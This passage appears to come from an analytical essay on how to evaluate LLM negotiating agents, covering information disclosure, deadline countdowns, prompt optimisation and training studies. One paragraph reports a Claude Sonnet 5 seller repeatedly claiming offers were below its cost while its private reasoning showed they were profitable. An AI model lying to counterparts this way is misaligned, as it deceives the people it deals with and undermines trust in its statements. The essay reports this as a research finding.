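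This delay is not necessarily the fault of either agent. The equilibrium strategy is the best response to an opponent that also plays the equilibrium. If a language model habitually refuses first offers, its counterpart may do better to open with a tough price and concede later than to make the equilibrium offer at once. The benchmark therefore measures how far the pair is from rational play by both sides. The simulator's reference policy, by contrast, was the best response to the opponent that the agent actually faced.

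The study also does not test the effect of supplying information, because the buyer always knew its demand and the seller never did. One of the additional experiments varied only the odds that the seller assigned to high demand, from 30% to 70%. An evaluator could test this effect by telling the seller the buyer's demand and rerunning the same conditions.

The game's payoffs suggest where that disclosure would matter. The best contract is for 80 units when average demand is 80, with a joint gain of about 2,161, and for 40 units when average demand is 40, with a joint gain of about 961. Suppose the seller believes what the buyer says about demand and takes a fraction *s* of the corresponding gain. A high-demand buyer that tells the truth earns 2,161 × (1 − *s*). If it pretends that demand is low, it gets only 40 units but will almost certainly sell them all, so it earns 1,200 − 961*s*. Lying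 earns the buyer more only if *s* is above about 0.80.

Rubinstein's formula gives a seller who makes the first offer 53% of the gain when both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. The buyer then has no reason to lie, so telling the seller the true demand should be worth little beyond saving some time. If the buyer's discount factor falls to 0.4 and the seller's stays at 0.9, the seller's share rises to 94%. A high-demand buyer would then earn about 135 by being honest and about 299 by lying, so telling the seller the true demand would protect the seller from a costly lie. An evaluator who averaged the two cases could miss the large effect in the second.

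Language models do make false claims of this kind. In one negotiation from the study by Erdogan and colleagues, a GPT-5.1 buyer valued an item at 26.6, and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4. The buyer offered 23.3, 25 and 26, all of which would have given the seller a profit. The seller replied each time that the offer was below its cost, although it noted in its private reasoning that 25 would earn it 2.6. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25, and the talks failed.

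The buyer's belief was wrong, but the buyer may still have reasoned well. With the hand-written simulator, the evaluator knows how likely each type of seller is to send each message. Here, the correct belief depends on how often Sonnet lies about its costs in this situation, and the evaluator could only estimate that from many other negotiations.

### Missing facts about the agent's own user

An agent can also lack information about the person it represents. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees across six offices each brought in a book to give away. Each participant chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then used that conversation to trade with other participants' agents.

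The participants also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their users. On average, an agent ranked the same book higher as its user did in 61% of pairs, or about 27 of the 45. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would have achieved 50%.

Anthropic concludes that the market fell short mostly because of what agents did not know about their participants, rather than how they traded. The 61% figure makes this plausible. If an agent accepts every swap in which it ranks the new book higher, and the books are typical pairs, its user will prefer the new book in 61% of those swaps. The other 39% will leave the user worse off, even if the agent never makes a trading mistake. The harm may be smaller than this suggests, because agents are probably more likely to misrank two books their user likes about equally than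 a favourite and a book the user would hate.

The ranking check shows that the agents had poor information. To measure how much this affected the outcome, the evaluator could rerun the same market, giving each agent its user's true ranking. If the users then received close to the best possible allocation of books, missing information would explain most of the original shortfall. If the outcome barely improved, the agents' trading or the market's rules would be the more likely cause.

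Anthropic reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. These reruns test how much the choice of trader matters, but they do not show the value of knowing the users better, because a new model may also interpret the same chat differently. Comparing the models' rankings with the users' own would help separate how well a model understands the users from how well it trades.

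The result also depends on how many agents receive the true rankings. If only one does, the evaluator learns how much better information helps a single user. If all of them do, the other agents will want different books and refuse different swaps, so the result describes the whole market. A user could gain a lot from being the only one with a well-informed agent, but much less once everyone has one.

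### What people do with the same information

Experiments with people show that information can change a bargain even when it should not matter to a selfish player. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan, in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), had pairs of people divide lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, $20 for one player and $5 for the other. Pairs that failed to agree got no tickets.

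A player always benefits from having more tickets, whatever the other player's prize is. Standard bargaining theory therefore predicts that knowing both prizes should not affect the division. But the tickets can be divided fairly in two obvious ways. An equal split gives the player with the $20 prize average winnings of $10 and the other player $2.50. Giving 20 tickets to the player with the $20 prize and 80 to the other gives each average winnings of $4. A player who knows only their own prize cannot work out the second division.

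Roth and Murnighan varied whether neither player, one player or both knew the two prizes, and whether the players knew who had this information. The division of the tickets depended mainly on whether the player with the $5 prize knew both prizes. When that player did, they tended to get more than half. Whether the players knew who was informed mainly affected how often they failed to agree, and they failed more often when they did not know.

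The experiment therefore separated private knowledge from public knowledge, as in the four conditions for the seller. It also shows that a benefit from information isn't always evidence of better inference. The players with the $5 prize learned that they had a good argument for a larger share, but nothing about what the other side would in theory accept. A language model trained on human writing might also respond to such an argument, but the simulator in TERMS-Bench never would.

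In Don Moore's experiments, published in 2004 as *Myopic Prediction, Self-Destructive Secrecy, and the Unexpected Benefits of Revealing Final Deadlines in Negotiation*, negotiators did better when they told the other side about their deadline, although they had expected revealing this weakness to hurt them. A final deadline ends the negotiation for both sides, but if only one side knows about it, only that side hurries.

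Suppose a seller plans to lower its price from 80 to 50 in equal steps over ten rounds. A buyer who secretly has to leave after round 4 will see the price fall only to 68. If the buyer reveals the deadline, the seller may make all its concessions in four rounds and reach 50 in time. In the simulator, by contrast, urgency puts pressure only on the counterpart and makes it concede faster. An evaluator who tells an agent that its counterpart is "under time pressure" should therefore specify whether the talks will end for both sides or whether only one side loses by waiting.

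To compare AI agents with people, an evaluator has to give both the same payoffs, number of rounds, private facts and information about what the other side knows. The evaluator also has to offer people a real reward for a good result and check that they understood the rules. Paying people may not be enough to give them the same goals as the agents, since a person may refuse a profitable offer out of pride. Paying in lottery tickets removes the effect of different attitudes to risk, but not of a dislike of unfairness.

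The counterpart also has to be the same for people and AI agents. If people negotiate with people and models with models, a difference in the value of information could come from the negotiator or the counterpart. A better design would give both the same counterpart, without telling it whether it is facing a person or an AI agent.

The evaluator should compare how much the same disclosure changes each group's results. For instance, if people's surplus share rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the agent's from 0.65 to 0.67, the agent is the better negotiator in both conditions, but people gain more from the information. The agent may have had less left to gain, however, so its smaller increase does not prove that it used the information badly.

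Such comparisons need many participants, because a person who has seen an episode in one condition cannot start fresh in another. In the earlier example, detecting a 5-point effect without pairing took 392 episodes in each condition. Detecting a 5-point difference between two such effects takes twice as many, 784 in each of the four conditions. Running far more episodes with the AI agent reduces the number of people needed, but the evaluator would still need at least 392 human negotiations with the information and 392 without it.

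## Testing a diagnosis by trying the remedy

A diagnosis of why an agent falls short implies which change will improve its performance, so an evaluator can test the diagnosis by making that change.

| Diagnosis | Remedy that should help | Result that would count against the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Poor inference | Correct beliefs, or practice in forming them | Beliefs improve but gains do not |
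| Poor action on uncertain facts | Better rules for choosing offers, with no new facts | The agent follows the rules and gains nothing |
| Poor action on known facts | The same, tested with the counterpart's limit revealed | Gains with the limit revealed stay low |
| Unavoidable uncertainty | More facts about the counterpart | A change to the agent alone closes the gap |

In the one-offer example, the tone-deaf buyer always offers 40 and earns 30. Giving it the correct probabilities raises its average earnings to 35, but telling it to offer 5 less lowers them to 17.5, because only sellers with a limit of 20 accept an offer of 35. The overpaying buyer has both faults, so either remedy helps. Its average earnings rise from 25 to 30.5 with correct probabilities, to 30 with lower offers, and to 35 with both.

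An agent that improves with any new instruction may just be taking more care, so an evaluator should also try a remedy that the diagnosis predicts will fail. A failed remedy also gives evidence about the cause. For example, the give-and-ask template did not help the car-trading agents, so they probably needed more than a format for proposing trades.

### Agents that lose track of time

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) looked for a fault and tried remedies in the same study, *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Temporal Awareness Failures in LLM Strategic Dialogues*. Two copies of a model played a hiring manager and a job candidate negotiating seven terms, such as salary, location and start date. Each side had private point values for every option and an outside offer worth 4,500 points. The talks ended after 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used the time it would take to speak at 150 words per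 minute, and the agents knew this rule.

In one condition, the agents were told only the total time, at the start, while in the other, every message also gave the time left, such as "137 seconds left". GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, closed 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) without the countdown and 97 of 300 (32%) with it. For offers of equal value to the recipient under the same time limit, the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.38. The offers hardly changed. The average first offer was worth a combined 20,088 points to the two sides without the countdown and 20,046 with it.

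The researchers then replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine messages in total. The same model closed 98% to 100% of these negotiations. The timed talks had averaged about seven messages, so a lack of messages does not explain the agents' failures under the time limit.

The countdown fixed only part of the problem. Even with 360 seconds, agents that saw it closed 56% of negotiations, compared with 11% without it. Agents closed more deals when the researchers replaced the countdown with a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching and they should act with urgency, although the reminder did not include the time left. The agents therefore also had trouble deciding to accept when they knew how much time was left, which is a problem of control.

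However, the reminder appeared in every round, even when plenty of time remained, so it may have made the agents hasty instead of teaching them to manage time. Repeating the test with a very distant deadline would show whether they accept worse terms when they have no need to hurry.

### Long messages and hidden delays

Sehgal and colleagues tested seven models in ten configurations. The countdown did not lower any configuration's average deal rate across the three time limits, but the increase was statistically significant in only five of the ten configurations.

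| Model | Deals without countdown | Deals with countdown | Messages per negotiation, with countdown | Words per message, with countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% | 6.1 | 98 |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% | 7.3 | 87 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% | 8.1 | 44 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 | 96 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 3.0 | 202 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0% | 0% | 3.2 | 200 |

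Message length is a simpler explanation for Claude Sonnet 4.5's poor results than the weak negotiating skill that Sehgal and colleagues suggest. A 200-word message takes 80 seconds to speak, so a 240-second negotiation has room for only three. A countdown cannot help an agent that keeps writing long messages, but an instruction to stay under 50 words might. The researchers report the comparison with message limits only for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, so the other models might have closed most deals with more turns.

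The clock also counted the time the model took to compute its reply. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on wrote about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of private reasoning per message and had time for only about two messages. An agent can estimate speaking time by counting words, but it cannot observe how long its reply took to compute. When the researchers removed speaking time from the clock, the countdown raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate in 30-second negotiations from 1% to 84%. In that version, the agents had no way to work out the remaining time without the countdown, so their failure without it was not a failure of reasoning.

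### Why a clock is a cleaner test than a secret

Telling an agent the counterpart's reservation price spares it the hard part of the task, but an agent told that it has 40 seconds left still has to judge whether the current offer is good enough. Both sides would normally know the time left, so disclosing it reveals no private information. A company can also easily give its agent a clock, but can seldom find out a supplier's lowest price.

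Both sides saw the countdown, so the study doesn't show how much a clock helps one agent. Either side could have become more willing to accept offers, and each could have responded to the other's change. Showing the countdown to one side at a time would separate these effects.

### Rewriting the agent's instructions

Zhang and colleagues tried to improve an agent's decisions without giving it new facts about its counterpart. They used GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, played a batch of negotiations, and Claude Opus 4.6 read the records and rewrote the strategic advice in the prompt. Opus saw only what the agent itself could see, so it could not pass on the counterpart's limit. They used 72 episodes for training, 144 for validation, and 1,800 others for the final test.

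The average score on the final test rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the distance to the reference policy. This score is not the surplus share used elsewhere, because it gives the agent a full point for walking away when no deal is possible. A third of the episodes were of this kind. If the agent handled all of them correctly with both prompts, the published figures imply roughly the following results for the other two thirds:

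| Episodes in which a deal was possible | Original prompt | Optimised prompt | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals closed | 99% | 89% | 99% |
| Average share in closed deals | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Surplus share, counting no deal as zero | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.91 |

With the new prompt, the agent lost about one feasible deal in ten but earned much more from the rest. The gain of 0.15 is about twice the 0.078 that GPT-5 gained from being told the formulas and the counterpart's family, urgency and stance. The comparison is rough because the two experiments may have used different levels of reasoning effort, but it fits earlier evidence that GPT-5 takes nearly all of the surplus when it knows the reservation price and only about 60% when it doesn't.

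The advice may also have improved the agent's inference. It told the agent to treat a counterpart that barely changes its offers as a sign that no deal is possible, and an agent that holds out longer sees more counter-offers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues could separate the effect of better inference from that of better offers by running both prompts with the correct posterior supplied. If the new prompt kept its full advantage, better offers would be the likely reason.

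### Lack of skill or limits of prompting?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the remaining 62% of the gap requires strategic action under uncertainty and that their test is robust to prompt engineering. Their evidence for this is weak because it comes from one optimisation of one model at low reasoning effort.

The final prompt also contains poor advice for this simulator, so a better prompt probably exists. It recommends accepting good offers early in case the counterpart walks away, but the counterpart never leaves before round 5 and never walks away from an offer it could accept. The prompt also tells the agent to accept immediately any offer worth more than half of the maximum gain, which the agent cannot calculate without knowing the counterpart's limit.

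A prompt of this kind is unlikely to close the whole gap, because the reference policy has the formulas, the counterpart's family and the hidden tone labels. A fairer test of skill would give the agent the formulas and a step-by-step procedure based on the reference policy's play. If the agent then came close to the reference, it could carry out a good strategy but had not found one itself. If it made mistakes following the procedure, better advice would not be enough.

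### What training changed

Training can change an agent more deeply than a prompt can. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, to buy and sell single items. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then had them negotiate against GPT-4.1 using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a higher reward.

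Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in closed deals, but most of the models then closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes. The table shows two examples with GPT-4.1 as the opponent, for items on which a deal was possible. The last row for each model multiplies its deal rate by its share in closed deals.

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
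|---|---|---|---|
| 14B seller: deals closed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B seller: share in closed deals | 39.4% | at most 68% | 40.2% |
| 14B seller: share, counting no deal as zero | 38% | at most 34% | 40% |
| 8B buyer: share in closed deals | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 8B buyer: share, counting no deal as zero | 12% | 28% | at most 20% |

Imitation made the 14B seller worse overall, because it lost half its deals. The 8B buyer improved in both respects, and its deal rate rose from 53.5% to 69.8%. It had been the weakest negotiator before training, so the demonstrations may have taught it the basics.

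When no profitable deal existed, the 8B seller accepted a loss in 4% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1 before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward for this reversal. The outcome part of the reward equals the surplus share if there is a deal and zero otherwise. An agent that accepts a losing deal also gets zero, the same as one that rightly walks away, which could explain the reversal. Bergemann and colleagues have not yet tried the proposed remedy, a penalty for losing deals.

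But this diagnosis does not explain the 8B buyer's decline. The outcome part of the reward measures the buyer's share with failures counted as zero, which the table shows fell from 28% to at most 20% against the opponent used in training. A reward that favours closing deals would not by itself cause a model to earn a lower reward. The model may have gained more from the other parts of the reward, which covered correct formatting and consistent offers, or the training may not have worked well. A penalty for losing deals would not fix either problem.

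The study also never varied what the models knew about the other side, so it does not show whether imitation improved their beliefs or their offers. One result suggests that the models learned general habits. Against o3-mini, which played no part in the training, the 8B buyer's share rose from 1.8% to 31.5% when its own limit was in the lowest fifth. Testing the models before and after imitation with the counterpart's limit revealed would show how much of the improvement remains when they don't have to infer that limit.

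### The same agents with real product prices

A diagnosis is more useful if it holds beyond the test that produced it. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 of their 13 models on the product version of their test, which is based on 831 Amazon products. The ranking by surplus share was largely the same in both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order. Without GPT-4o-mini, which came last in both, the correlation is 0.87.

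The scores changed more than the ranking shows. GLM-5.1 fell from second place to fifth, and Qwen3.6-Plus's surplus share fell by 0.112 while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 0.032. Zhang and colleagues suggest that strong models made better use of the known market price.

The cue penalty shrank in this version, but Zhang and colleagues report that an "inference penalty" grew for ten of the 11 models. This penalty is the average surplus share against Candid and Taciturn counterparts minus the share against Expressive and Strategic ones. Candid and Taciturn counterparts react less to the agent's recent offers, so knowing their type should help more. Yet in the product version, all 11 models did worse against them, and the typical penalty grew by 0.045. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents fail to use their knowledge of the counterpart's type to make better offers.

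Price noise may be a better explanation. The simulator's noise is a fixed percentage of the public price scale. In the product version, that scale was typically $1,694 wide, while the bargaining range was typically only about $29 wide. The noise therefore has a standard deviation of about $17 for a Candid seller and $51 for an Expressive one. Suppose each seller is neutral, has an urgency of 0.5 and has just asked for $29 more than its limit, and the buyer has not been conceding. Because a seller never raises its price or goes below its limit, the noise increases its average concession, to about $10 for the Candid seller and $13 for the Expressive one. On the original 100-point scale, both would concede about 6.5 points if they had just asked for 25 points more than their limits. The agents could therefore have done better against Expressive sellers without any change in their own reasoning.

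The wide price scale also weakens the effect of a generous offer. In round 5, a neutral Candid seller with an urgency of 0.5 has about a 48% chance of accepting an offer at its limit. An offer that gives the seller the whole of a typical bargaining range raises this chance to about 80% on the original scale, but only to about 50% in the product version. The counterpart therefore behaves differently even though its formulas are the same. An evaluator could rescale the formulas to the product's own price history, or run the simple concession programs, which make no inferences, and check whether they show the same penalty.

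Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents' bottlenecks come from the agents, not from the artificial prices. But they report no product-price results for the four information conditions, so it is unknown whether Claude Opus 4.7 would still appear limited by uncertainty, or GPT-4o-mini by control. The ranking cannot answer this question, because two agents can keep their ranks while the reasons for their losses change.

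### From buying to selling, and from programs to people

A diagnosis may not carry over from one role to the other. In the original test, 12 of the 13 models took a larger surplus share as sellers than as buyers, although the simulator's formulas for the two roles are mirror images. Claude Opus 4.7's share was 0.111 higher as a seller, while that of GPT-4o-mini, the exception, was 0.065 lower. An evaluator repairing a buying agent should therefore calculate its gaps from its episodes as a buyer.

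None of the three studies tested its remedies on people. Zhang and colleagues call human studies an important next step, and Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human results under the same time limits for comparison. The optimised prompt would be worth testing with people because some of its advice could backfire. It tells the agent to open aggressively and make only token concessions near the end, and a person may resent these tactics even though a program tolerates them.

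An evaluator could randomly assign each participant to negotiate with GPT-5 under either the original or the optimised prompt. If the true gain were 15 points, as it was against the simulator, and the standard deviation were again 25 points, about 44 negotiations with each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the gain.
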